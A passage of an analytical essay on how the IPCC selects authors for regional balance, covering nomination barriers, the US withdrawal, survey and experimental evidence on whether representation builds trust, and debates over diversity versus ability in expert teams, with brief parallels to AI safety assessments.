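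The less precise part of the rule, on "appropriate representation", has probably mattered more, because it gives people inside the IPCC grounds to object to a proposed list of authors. While the IPCC was choosing authors for the fifth assessment, its Bureau asked the physical science group to reconsider the geographical balance of its proposed team. For *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, Standring and Lidskog (2021) interviewed people involved in selection and found that the working groups' support staff look for candidates to fill gaps. Some selectors also measure expertise differently depending on a candidate's region. One told them that joining a report can help people who do not start with the strongest publication record.

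Candidates from developing and transition countries now seem to be at no disadvantage in selection, at least in Working Group III. They made up 590 of the 1,211 nominees, and the bureau chose 113 of them, or 19 per cent. It chose 109 of the other 621, or 18 per cent. These rates don't show whether the two groups were equally qualified. Developing and transition countries' share rose only slightly, from 49 per cent of nominees to 51 per cent of the team. To raise it much further, the bureau would need either different nominations or a much stronger preference for these candidates.

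The share of authors working in the South rose between the sixth and seventh assessments mostly because fewer were working in the North. The sixth assessment had 721 authors and the seventh has 664. Based on Carbon Brief's percentages, the number working in the South rose only from about 274 to 280, while the number working in the North fell by about sixty.

### The American nominations

The United States accounts for some of that fall. In February 2025 Donald Trump pulled the country out of the meeting in Hangzhou that agreed the outlines of the seventh assessment. He also reportedly ordered scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the US Global Change Research Program to stop work connected with IPCC assessments. The research program had hosted some of the support staff for Working Group III under a contract that ended the same month.

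The U.S. government's withdrawal disrupted the usual federal route for nominations, but observer organisations may also nominate authors of any nationality. The U.S. Academic Alliance for the IPCC, a network of universities with observer status, ran its own call for candidates. Tandon counted 74 authors at American institutions in the sixth assessment and 55 in the seventh, where only the United Kingdom has more. Almost no federal scientists remain. NOAA had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, who is listed as having retired in April 2025. The University of California, with five, now has more authors than any other American institution.

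If the United States had kept its 74 authors and nothing else had changed, the share of authors working in the South would have been 41 per cent instead of 42. The American withdrawal explains about one of the four percentage points gained since the sixth assessment. It also shows why it helps to let more than one kind of body nominate authors. Under UNSCEAR's rules, each member state sends its own scientists, so a government that lost interest could have left its country's experts unable to take part.

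### Why the shares still lag

Many potential authors' names never reach the selectors. In an IPCC survey, only about half of the focal points who replied from developing and transition countries had nominated anyone for the fourth assessment, compared with more than nine in ten from developed countries. Some focal points forward every application, while others choose among them first. Adam Standring told Tandon that in some countries this process is political and candidates have to be "friendly" to the government. An African author on the sixth assessment said their focal point never replied and they had to apply through an international organisation.

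Yamina Saheb's application shows how the rules can affect which country nominates a candidate. Saheb, an energy policy analyst who lives and works in Paris, was born in Algeria and holds French and Algerian citizenship. She first approached the French focal point, which warned her that competition among French candidates would be extremely tough. On its advice, she arranged for Algeria to nominate her with French support, and the IPCC chose her. She counts as Algerian by citizenship and French by workplace. Nothing about this was improper, and she may well have brought knowledge that the team lacked, but her selection did not add an author from an Algerian institution.

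Before the seventh assessment, the IPCC tried to widen the pool of nominees. During the six-week nomination period in 2025, Working Group III's bureau helped to run more than a dozen regional webinars, including separate ones for East, West, Central, North and southern Africa. Developing and transition countries accounted for 49 per cent of nominees, but without the same figure for the sixth assessment, one can't tell how much the webinars added. The IPCC still thinks that regional representation among nominees needs to improve "at subregional level", which suggests that some parts of a continent supply most of its candidates.

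Lack of time is another obstacle. The IPCC pays travel costs for authors from developing countries but pays nobody for the work itself, which takes several months over an assessment. In a survey by the IPCC's task group on gender, 55 per cent named lack of time as a barrier to taking part. Inadequate financial support from their home country was named by 31 per cent, as was trouble getting access to computers or research materials. The group received 533 replies from the 1,520 people it wrote to, and those who had given up for lack of time may have been less likely to answer. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired Working Group II for the sixth assessment, told Tandon that the authors with the fewest resources tended to drop out as the work went on, which an author list published at the start doesn't show.

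The IPCC works in English, which affects both the authors and the evidence. Authors who struggle to follow a fast discussion are less likely to interrupt it. They may also know of useful studies in their own languages that the rest of the team cannot read. Officially, authors can cite work in any UN language, but Saheb said "in practice, everything is in English". The reliance on English may help explain why English-speaking developing countries did so much better in Ho-Lem and colleagues' model, though many of those countries also have old ties to British and American universities.

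Saheb thought access to literature was the largest barrier. An assessment author has to read hundreds of papers, many in journals that charge for access, and a rich university pays for subscriptions that a poor one can't afford. The IPCC has arranged access through the UN Environment Programme, but she found it very complicated to use.

Publications also influence who is chosen as an author. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, advised candidates from developing countries that relevant peer-reviewed publications are among the most important factors in selection, although reports and local knowledge also count. The working groups have used citation counts and similar measures to compare candidates. Like IARC's searches of the literature, these measures favour people at well-funded institutions. More than three-quarters of the 1,000 leading climate scientists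 Reuters ranked in 2021 worked in Europe and North America, and five worked in Africa.

These numbers could reflect a shortage of experts or a failure to recognise them. Csanadi finds the first explanation unconvincing and points to a Carnegie database of more than 170 African organisations that do climate-related research. The database shows that African expertise exists, but not how many people in those organisations could assess the literature on a topic such as cloud physics. There may be enough experts for a chapter on farming but too few for one on climate models.

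Authors from different countries may have trained in the same places. In a 2016 article for *Nature Climate Change*, Corbera and his colleagues used CVs to map where authors who worked on the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions had trained, and who had written papers with whom. More had trained in the United States and the United Kingdom than anywhere else, although the official list attached them to a wider range of countries. An Indian economist with a doctorate from an American university, working in Delhi, is Southern by citizenship and workplace but may have learned the same methods as American colleagues. Corbera suggested that the IPCC might not be able to solve this problem, because a few institutions dominate advanced training. However, a degree does not fix someone's views for life, and an economist also learns from decades of work in India.

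### Influence within a team

An appointed author may still have little influence on the chapter. Coordinating lead authors have the most power, since they divide up the work and edit the drafts into a single chapter, and they often help draft the summary for policymakers. The IPCC usually appoints two per chapter and tries to choose one from a developed country and one from a developing or transition country. In interviews, IPCC participants have said that the author from the developed country leads in practice. That author often has a research assistant paid for by a government or university, while the other may be fitting the work around teaching.

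Some participants blame the imbalance on how authors are selected. When the InterAcademy Council surveyed people involved in the IPCC in 2010, one coordinating lead author complained of "politically correct appointments" and said half of the chapter's lead authors were not competent. A lead author from a developing country wrote that the team had welcomed members from such countries, but that they were "out of our intellectual depth".

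Others describe competent people whom the team ignored. Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018), in *Climate for women in climate science*, quote an African woman who was fluent in English, confident and as qualified as her colleagues, but who said she "was never listened to". The essay *Adverse Climate* collects similar accounts from sixth-assessment authors, particularly in Working Group II, and disputes the idea that merit alone determines who succeeds. Stricter selection is the remedy if the coordinating lead author was right, but it would change little if these accounts are right, because the people who run the meetings would need to run them differently. Both problems probably occur. Comments and personal accounts can't show how common either is, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to offer them.

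As a rough indication of scale, only 65 per cent of respondents to the survey on gender agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully. Tandon's interviews suggest some of the reasons. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the French co-chair of Working Group I for the sixth assessment, noticed that Europeans and Americans were used to speaking up and contradicting the person in charge, which people from some other cultures considered rude. She hired a company to train the authors in working together. Roberts distinguished improving the numbers from "actually having agency once you're in the room".

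Contributing authors and reviewers also tend to come from richer countries. In the first four assessments, about 90 per cent of contributing authors came from Annex I countries. From the second assessment to the fifth, experts from developing countries averaged 28 per cent of authors but only 13 per cent of reviewers. Their share of reviewers fell to 11 per cent in the fifth, so the drafts received few comments from the regions that the selection rule was meant to include.

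Meeting online helped some authors with small children or travel difficulties, but when the sixth assessment moved to video calls, poor connections cut some authors from developing countries off from the work.

For the seventh assessment, the IPCC and its partners are trying to give coordinating lead authors from developing countries some of the help that their counterparts elsewhere already have. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste (ICTP) and the InterAcademy Partnership run a programme that gives them chapter scientists, early-career researchers who support the chapter team and receive a stipend, equipment and travel money. The organisers and the coordinating lead authors chose 57 people from more than 5,000 applicants. The first volumes are due in mid-2028, so nobody can yet tell whether the extra help will change who shapes the text.

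## Does regional balance make governments and the public trust a report more?

The IPCC publicises how many countries its authors come from, as well as how many authors it has. One reason, according to the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, is that IPCC leaders thought a country's leaders were unlikely to accept an assessment unless scientists from that country had helped produce it (*Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*, a 2002 discussion paper for Harvard's Belfer Center).

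The belief that regional balance builds trust assumes that when a country's scientists become authors, its officials learn from them how the team reached its findings. It also assumes that the officials then come to regard the report as partly their own, and so use it when they make policy. Officials might also trust a report simply because they recognise a compatriot's name on it, but that trust may not last if they dislike a finding.

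Most of the research on the steps between a report's list of authors and a government's decision consists of case studies from India and Brazil in the 1990s and early 2000s. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) reports that researchers had studied the influence of global assessments less than that of national ones, and with less conclusive results. No study appears to cover all of the steps.

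### From authors to officials

The most detailed account comes from India. In *Climate Change Science and Policy* (1997), Kandlikar and Sagar examined how Indian researchers took part in the IPCC's first two assessments, of 1990 and 1995, and dealt with their own government. The research was based on detailed interviews, according to its journal version, *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India* (1999).

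Few of the authors were Indian. Kandlikar and Sagar's table has 24 Indian entries and 342 American ones across the three volumes of the 1995 assessment. In the physical science volume, the number of Indians fell from five in 1990 to three in 1995. India was better represented in the volume on the economics of climate change, with seven authors to the United Kingdom's five. The table combines all levels of authorship, so it doesn't show how many of these people led a chapter.

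India had fewer than a hundred people working continuously on climate change, and its senior scientists often wrote for the IPCC, ran research groups and advised the government all at once. They were well placed to explain to officials how an assessment had reached its findings. One environment minister discussed particular issues with scientists and campaigners before international meetings, but such contacts depended on personal connections. The environment ministry tended to ask a few Delhi organisations whose leaders it knew well, and it had few regular channels to anyone else.

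A single official in the ministry handled all IPCC business and other work from the 1992 Rio conference on the environment. The IPCC sent its requests for authors, reviewers and comments through this official's office. As a result, some qualified Indians never heard they could take part, while others received requests to review for several working groups.

A place on the IPCC did not bring much support at home either. One lead author, a monsoon modeller at one of India's best institutions, had spent five years asking Indian and foreign agencies for a computer that cost about $10,000, and they had turned him down every time.

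Kandlikar and Sagar concluded that a few people could not represent the concerns of such a diverse country, whatever their intentions. They thought it was more important for participants to take part in an active debate at home. A selection rule can't create that debate, because it depends on the ministry and the country's scientists.

These interviews are nearly thirty years old and provide little evidence about India's government today. Some countries still have the same problem, though. The African author on the IPCC's sixth assessment who never got a reply from their focal point had no better link with their government than many Indians had with theirs in the 1990s.

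### A sense of ownership

Some of the Indian researchers felt that contributions from poorer countries did not really shape the IPCC's content or the way it worked. Others thought they had at least raised their concerns. An author who doubts they had any influence is unlikely to tell officials at home that the report is partly their country's work.

Some researchers had a deeper worry that a global "consensus" document would endorse a process they saw as unequal. They believed that richer countries had more say over the agenda, more money and a better chance of getting their ideas accepted. Someone who holds that view may object more to a report with a few Indian authors than to one with none, because their names make the consensus look more global than it is.

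The political scientist Frank Biermann found the same complaint outside India. In *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* (2000), which covers assessments of climate change, the ozone layer and biodiversity, he wrote that many experts from developing countries disputed the claim of a global scientific consensus.

Brazil is a harder case for the view that participation builds trust, because Brazilian scientists had taken part and Lahsen still found officials there who distrusted climate science. A later report on Brazil, *The role of unstated mistrust and disparities in scientific capacity* (2006), treats trust as one of several influences on climate science and policy, including geopolitics and culture. If officials leave their mistrust unstated, as the title suggests, a government's public approval of an assessment is poor evidence of what they believe.

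Where IPCC authors trained may explain some of this distrust, since many studied in the United States or the United Kingdom. An official who suspects that climate science serves rich countries may be just as wary of a Brazilian author who trained in California.

Foreign funding can have a similar effect. Foreign agencies paid for most of the climate policy research in India, and Kandlikar and Sagar thought donors used this research to promote their own view of India's role. The American aid agency, for example, helped pay for a conference in India that promoted "joint implementation", under which a country gets credit for emission cuts it finances elsewhere. The Indian government had shown little enthusiasm for the idea. A ministry might hesitate to regard research funded this way as Indian, even if all the researchers were Indian.

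Officials can also have good scientific reasons for distrust. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency applied emission rates from European and North American studies to Indian rice fields and estimated that they gave off 37.8 million tonnes of methane a year. With initial funding from the Indian government, about fifty researchers from sixteen Indian laboratories then took measurements at seventeen sites and arrived at about 4 million tonnes.

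According to Kandlikar and Sagar, the international research community effectively ignored this result, perhaps partly because Indian scientists often published in journals that few people abroad could get. By 1997 the best estimate for all the world's rice fields had fallen from 100 million tonnes to 60 million, though it remained very uncertain. Indian officials had more reason to trust their own scientists' figure because it came from Indian fields. An Indian author with only the American estimate would have given them little reason to accept that estimate.

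### Use by governments

Even a government that trusts an assessment may not use it. Biermann's *Institutions for scientific advice* (2002), a study of the influence of global assessments in developing countries, found that they had a limited effect in India, partly because global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda. Kandlikar and Sagar similarly describe Indian policymakers as preoccupied with economic reform and, when they raised climate change abroad, worried mainly about what cutting emissions would do to growth. More Indian authors would probably not have changed those priorities.

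Kandlikar and Sagar counted participation as one of five gaps that can hinder an international assessment in a country like India, along with resources, relevance, perceptions and the way a government makes policy. They still thought participation mattered, and warned that international assessments could lose credibility in India if assessors never heard about the issues important to the country, or heard about them and ignored them.

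The Global Biodiversity Assessment had a wide spread of authors, but governments had not requested it and it went largely unused. One scientist who took part said it "sank like a lead balloon", and Cash and Clark report that countries did not draw on it for their own conservation work.

American participation in an assessment is unlikely to persuade a president who rejects its purpose to accept it. Few countries have taken part in the IPCC as much as the United States, yet the US government withdrew from planning the seventh assessment and later voted against the members of the UN AI panel.

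### Surveys and experiments

Case studies can show at which step regional balance fails to lead to trust, but they can't measure how much a change in procedure adds to trust. The best evidence on that comes from experiments about international organisations. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) reports an experiment that the polling company YouGov ran in late 2016 with 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States.

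The researchers randomly assigned participants to seven groups. In six groups of around 820 people, participants read one favourable sentence about an organisation. The seventh, a control group, read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The experiment covered the UN Security Council, the UN's climate convention, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and one regional body for each country, such as the European Union for Germans.

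All six sentences raised confidence, by between 0.241 and 0.419 points with all the organisations pooled. The largest gain was about the size of the control group's gap in average confidence between the climate convention and the IMF. The table shows the results for the three global organisations alone.

| What participants read about the organisation | Gain in confidence (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|
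| Its actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | 0.528 |
| It responds on time | 0.460 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.425 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.383 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.368 |
| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | 0.256 |

The sentence about an equal say comes closest to regional representation, and it had the smallest effect. Some of the differences between sentences may be due to chance, but the equal-say sentence was also the only one that did not significantly raise confidence in the IMF, where rich countries have long had more votes.

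For the climate convention, none of the six sentences had a significant effect. Stockholm University's summary of the research, *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, suggests that people's existing beliefs probably determine what they think of climate organisations, so reforming these organisations would win over few people. This may be too pessimistic, because each organisation's results rest on less data than the pooled results, which makes a small effect hard to detect. The survey also took place less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement, when many people may already have made up their minds.

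The researchers also suggest that people respond more to new information about organisations they know less well. If so, a little-known panel, such as either of the AI assessments, might gain more from explaining how it chose its authors, though nobody seems to have tried this.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about author teams. An equal say in the IMF's decisions gives governments voting power, whereas an author from Kenya on a scientific panel doesn't vote on Kenya's behalf. Participants rated organisations that lend money or negotiate treaties, and weren't asked whether they believed a scientific finding. The sentences were also all positive. People tend to react more strongly to bad news, so an assessment might lose more trust by leaving out a region than it would gain by including one, but the experiment didn't test this.

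Other research that Dellmuth and Tallberg review does suggest that people care who takes part. Bernauer and Gampfer found in 2013 that citizens saw environmental decisions as more legitimate when civil society groups were involved. Johnson found in 2011 that organisations were seen as less legitimate when they gave powerful states special rights, such as a veto.

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same scientific report while varying only its authors' nationalities, or to have asked them to choose between a more expert panel and a more representative one. Nor does any seem to have tested government officials, whose trust the IPCC's leaders were trying to win.

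### Accuracy and independence

Some people would expect a regional rule to reduce trust. They think governments trust an assessment because it is accurate and independent, and would take a visible quota as a sign that the selectors passed over better candidates. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite Chan and colleagues (2016), who argue that the IPCC's legitimacy rests primarily on its scientific expertise.

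UNSCEAR gives this view some support, because other UN bodies rely on its reports even though it reserves no seats for regions. Even so, states have argued for years about who may join, since a country can accept the committee's science and also want a seat.

There is little evidence that quotas lower trust in a report. The IPCC author's complaint about "politically correct appointments" shows that a regional rule can reduce respect for colleagues within a team, but nobody appears to have measured whether governments or the public think less of the report as a result. The IPCC's rule is also a weak test of whether quotas lower trust, because its minimum is much milder than a quota that fills half the seats.

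The survey experiment can't settle the argument because it didn't test whether better-qualified authors would make people trust a report more. Dellmuth and Tallberg class two of the sentences as "technocratic", a category that includes expertise, but one was about responding on time and the other about effective action. Participants read nothing about experts. The results do show that people value competence as well as fairness.

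Selecting for expertise can look unfair too. A well-known Indian researcher told Kandlikar and Sagar that "everybody invites their friends" to take part in the IPCC. Someone who believes this will doubt even a list of eminent authors, because they may have been chosen as friends. Wider membership does not necessarily remove that suspicion. Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, said in 2010 that the G20 group of large economies might be more representative than the G7 but was still "arbitrary", because it had appointed itself. Both complaints are about how members were chosen, so publishing the criteria and the reasons for each choice would partly answer them.

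*Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) argues that rules on participation have to balance credibility, salience and legitimacy. This is more plausible than the idea that authority comes only from expertise or only from representation, but it doesn't specify how many seats to reserve.

### Cause and effect

If researchers found that governments with more authors on an assessment trusted it more, the greater representation might have increased their trust, or governments that already trusted the assessment might have nominated more people.

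The second explanation could easily mislead. Suppose twenty governments trust an assessment and nominate ten people each, while another twenty have doubts and nominate two each. If the selectors choose one nominee in five from both groups, the trusting countries will average two authors each and the doubtful ones 0.4. When the report comes out, countries with more authors will receive it better, even if those authors never changed an official's mind.

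Wealth could create the same pattern, because a rich country has more scientists to nominate and more civil servants to read the report. Distrust can also lead a country to take part, which would hide a real benefit of participation. India paid for its methane measurements because it doubted foreign figures, and a government with similar doubts about an assessment might nominate people to monitor it.

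Governments have kept approving the IPCC's summaries as its authors have become more varied, but this may not show that they trust the reports more, because a government may accept a summary only because its delegates removed a sentence they disliked. Csanadi suggests in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment that a lack of diverse expertise may be holding back climate efforts. Counting authors can't confirm this, because climate policy depends on many things besides who wrote the report.

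Researchers could test this better by comparing countries whose candidates were narrowly selected for one IPCC volume with countries whose candidates narrowly missed, and counting how often each government cited the volume in its climate plans. All of these governments would have cared enough to nominate someone, which would remove part of the difference in prior trust. The researchers would need the selectors' rankings and would have to account for places given to fill regional gaps.

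An experiment could test more quickly whether regional balance increases trust. Officials in several countries could read the same finding about an AI risk, with the authors' names and countries varied at random, and say how much they believed it and whether they would pass it to a minister. Governments are the main readers of the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel's work, but there appears to be no such study of either.

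## Does a more varied author team change the findings or make agreement harder?

Regional balance among authors may change what a report contains. Authors from more places may know of evidence that a less varied team would miss. They may also judge the same evidence differently, which could correct mistakes or only prolong the debate.

### Evidence that a team might miss

The IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who reviewed more than 14,000 papers. They acknowledged having much better data for some parts of the world than others, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *ANALYSIS-Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*. Studies from developing countries often lacked peer review, were not available in English, or covered only one country, which made them hard to compare. Researchers also tended to study regions that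 interested the Global North.

A local author can close some of these gaps. Suppose a weather service in Senegal has published thirty years of rainfall records in French-language reports, but never in a journal. An author who has worked with the service will know that the records exist and which rain gauges are reliable. The IPCC began to consider grey literature in languages other than English only for its sixth assessment, so authors who read those languages can now contribute more.

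Assessment authors run no new studies, so a local author can't supply records that nobody has collected. Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi climate researcher who worked on the IPCC's third and fourth assessments, blamed a lack of money. He told the foundation that poorer countries spend far less on climate science, and that when rich governments pay for research there, the lead investigators often come from the global North.

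Biodiversity assessors face a similar problem. A study in *Conservation Letters* looked at the most-published authors in thirteen leading journals of ecology, evolution and conservation between 1945 and 2019. More than three-quarters of them came from the United States, Britain, Australia, Germany and Canada. An IPBES team with members from every region would still have to work from that literature.

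A local author can point out gaps in the evidence. For example, if nobody has tested whether an AI model's safeguards work in Amharic, an Ethiopian author is more likely to notice, and to stop the team from writing that there is no evidence of a problem.

Some gaps in assessments have little to do with which regions the authors come from. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, point out that the IPCC's projections had left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release. Permafrost holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. Much of the permafrost is in Canada and Alaska, and the IPCC has always had many North American authors.

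All this shows where the literature is thin, but not how much extra authors improve a report. The Indian measurements of methane from rice fields are closer to evidence of that, since they suggested that an American estimate was about nine times too high, but the improvement came from fieldwork rather than a change of authors. A better test would compare the regional sources cited in similar chapters, some with an author from the region and some without.

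### Averaging estimates

Authors who have read the same studies can still draw different conclusions from them, and their errors may partly cancel out. For numerical estimates there is an exact rule. Take *n* estimates, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, with a mean of *c*, and call the true value θ. Then:

(*c* − θ)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − θ)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

The squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which is their spread around the group's mean. This follows from splitting each member's error into the member's deviation from the mean and the mean's own error: *s*ᵢ − θ = (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ). Squaring gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products add up to zero across the group because deviations from a mean always do. Averaging the remaining terms and rearranging them gives the rule.

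Suppose the true value is 50 and three teams try to estimate it.

| Estimates | Mean | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56, 58, 60 | 58 | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |
| 40, 58, 64 | 54 | 120 | 104 | 16 |
| 58, 64, 70 | 64 | 220 | 24 | 196 |

Variety improves a team's mean estimate only when its members' errors offset each other. The second team's members are less accurate on average than the first team's, but their mean is much closer to the truth because one of them guessed too low and the other two guessed too high. The third team's estimates also vary more than the first team's, but its mean is far worse because everyone guessed too high.

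Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, warns against reading the rule as advice to increase the variance. Replacing one author usually changes both the members' average squared error and the variance of their estimates, so the group's error may rise or fall. The squared error of the group's mean can never exceed the members' average squared error, so choosing more accurate estimators lowers the largest possible group error, while choosing more varied ones does not.

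Assessment authors seldom take a simple average of their estimates, and sometimes doing so would be a mistake. If nine researchers had used the American methane figure of about 38 million tonnes and one had used the Indian figure of about 4 million, their average would have been nearly 35 million. A team that checked where each figure came from could have reached a much better estimate.

The effect of a more varied team also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research showing that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more in hard technical or mathematical problems. An AI assessment involves both kinds of task, since its authors might have to estimate how often criminals will misuse a model and also check whether a safety test used sound statistics.

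### Hong and Page's theorem

People who solve problems together can also build on each other's answers. Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) claimed that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers will outperform a team of the pool's best performers. Page later used this reasoning in *Making the Difference* to defend companies' spending on diversity, arguing that tools used in combination can achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone.

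The "problem solvers" in the theorem are procedures that take one possible answer and return another. The theorem needs several conditions:

- All the solvers score answers in the same way, and exactly one answer is best.
- No solver ever makes an answer worse, but each sometimes stops short of the best one.
- Whenever the group has not reached the best answer, at least one solver in the pool can improve on the current one.
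- One solver performs better on average than any other.
- Solvers take turns until none of them can improve the answer.
- Selectors can draw as many identical copies of each solver as they like.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will do better than an equally large group of the best individual performers.

Romaniega gives an example with four answers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Solver 1 turns *a* into *b* and *c* into *d*, but can't improve *b*. Solver 2 can only turn *b* into *c*, and Solver 3 can only turn *a* into *b*. Averaged over the four starting answers, Solver 1 scores 0.75 and each of the others about 0.69.

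A new member helps a group only if they can make progress where the others are stuck. A hundred copies of Solver 1 that start from *a* will get stuck at *b*. If Solver 2 joins, the group can move from *b* to *c*, and Solver 1 can finish from there. Even the two weaker solvers together average 0.81, which is higher than any number of copies of Solver 1. But adding Solver 3 to Solver 1 doesn't help, because Solver 1 can already do everything Solver 3 can.

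In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as published because it needed a further condition, that no two answers have the same score. She argued that, with that correction, the conclusion does little more than restate the assumptions. Those assumptions already imply that all the solvers together will always succeed and that the best one alone will sometimes fail.

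Her other main objection is that the theorem compares a team that includes every solver, even the best one, with a team made up only of copies of the best solver. Suppose there are six solvers and a selector picks fifty at random by throwing a die. The fifty will almost certainly include all six. If the selector instead draws 10,000 and keeps the best fifty, these will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. No assessment has to choose between two such teams.

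Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, in which ten random solvers beat the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she picked teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, those teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness. Other simulations suggest that the result depends on the problem, and that the best performers win when similar answers have similar values. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

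Romaniega went further and proved an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity. In his model, one member of the diverse group makes one answer worse, and the discussion ends if two members keep reversing each other's changes. This is more realistic than a model in which the group never disagrees, but it too builds much of the conclusion into the assumptions. His able group still needs someone who can make progress when the others are stuck.

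Thompson's objections are strong enough that nobody should cite the theorem as proof that a regional quota will improve a report. But they don't show that the ten most eminent specialists make the best team, since those ten may all know the same things.

### Nationality and ways of thinking

By diversity, Hong and Page meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences of race, gender, age or life experience, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*. They were not writing about nationality, which matters to their argument only if people of different nationalities also tend to approach problems differently.

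Including authors from more countries often won't change the findings or make agreement harder, since many IPCC authors from different countries trained at the same universities. Two Americans from different disciplines may hardly agree on what counts as evidence. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, trace a dispute over the IPCC's sea-level projections to different modelling strategies. An author's nationality would have been a poor guide to which strategy they preferred.

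Nationality is probably a better guide when a judgement depends on local conditions or values. De Pryck and Hulme also mention disputes within the IPCC about the value of human lives and about how much each country has contributed to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. On such questions, authors from rich and poor countries may well start from different assumptions. Whether job losses in call centres count as a major risk would be a similar question for an AI assessment.

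Studies of real groups have found both positive and negative effects of diversity on performance, according to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*. Selectors who want different ways of thinking would do better to look at candidates' methods and past judgements than to rely on nationality alone.

### How authors reach agreement

De Pryck and Hulme point out that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how IPCC authors reach a consensus. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether regional variety slows them down. The IPCC's teams have kept producing agreed chapters while the share of authors working in the South has risen from 10 to 42 per cent, so variety at that level has evidently not prevented agreement, although it may have slowed the work or led to vaguer wording.

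Authors with similar backgrounds can also disagree. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same evidence.

Variety can also make an agreement more convincing. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, several lines of evidence point the same way, and the experts come from diverse social backgrounds. Ten authors who agree are more likely to be making the same mistake if they all come from one laboratory than if they come from ten countries and trained in different places.

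Miller's first condition is harder to meet when authors come from different disciplines, as they do at the IPCC. A physicist and an anthropologist may disagree about whether fifty interviews with farmers are good evidence of a change in rainfall, even if both come from Peru. De Pryck and Hulme expect unstructured discussion to work less well as the IPCC brings in more kinds of knowledge. A team may therefore find it harder to agree because its members come from different disciplines, and observers may wrongly blame the mix of countries.

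### Caution within author teams

Agreement has its own risks. Brysse and colleagues reviewed studies that compared IPCC projections with later observations and concluded that the IPCC had more often underestimated climate change than exaggerated it. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The researchers call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it to scientific norms such as restraint and objectivity, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for alarming claims than for reassuring ones.

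The researchers think that fear of public criticism pushes scientists in the same direction. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and critics in the press accused the agency of crying wolf. The researchers also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. One of them, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many recent IPCC scenarios had been worse than the published ones.

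The closest look at a team's decision comes from the IPCC's treatment of Antarctica in its fourth assessment, published in 2007. During its preparation, new observations showed that parts of the ice sheet were changing faster than the models had predicted. The authors assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at a roughly constant rate and did not try to forecast how the flow might speed up. They could also have used the models with warnings attached, presented several rougher estimates, or described their figure as a probable minimum. Their range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.18 to 0.59 metres. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

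Brysse and colleagues suggest that caution may be stronger in groups than in individuals, but the case is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Several of the authors said they had made the best judgement they could at the time, and some of the relevant studies had missed the deadline. The higher estimates are also forecasts for 2100, so they may turn out to be wrong. The IPCC's record is also mixed, since its first assessment predicted more warming than later occurred.

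Oppenheimer and colleagues examined the same kind of decision at greater length in *Discerning Experts*, a 2019 book about assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea-level rise. They considered how organisers identify experts and how an assessment's organisation and management affect its authors' judgements. Three environmental subjects are a small sample, since the US National Research Council alone produces more than 200 assessments a year, according to *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019), from Local NPR for the Cape, Coast & Islands.

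If scientists everywhere learn the same restraint, choosing authors from more countries will not correct it. Brysse and colleagues argue that American politics cannot explain this restraint, partly because the IPCC's authors come from all over the world. A team that shared it would resemble the one that estimated 58, 64 and 70, except that its members would all guess too low. Evidence about climate scientists doesn't show whether AI researchers lean the same way.

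### Approval by governments

The authors made the Antarctic decision themselves. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line at a later stage, when one objection can hold up a sentence that all the authors support. De Pryck and Hulme treat this approval as a different form of consensus from the one authors reach within a chapter.

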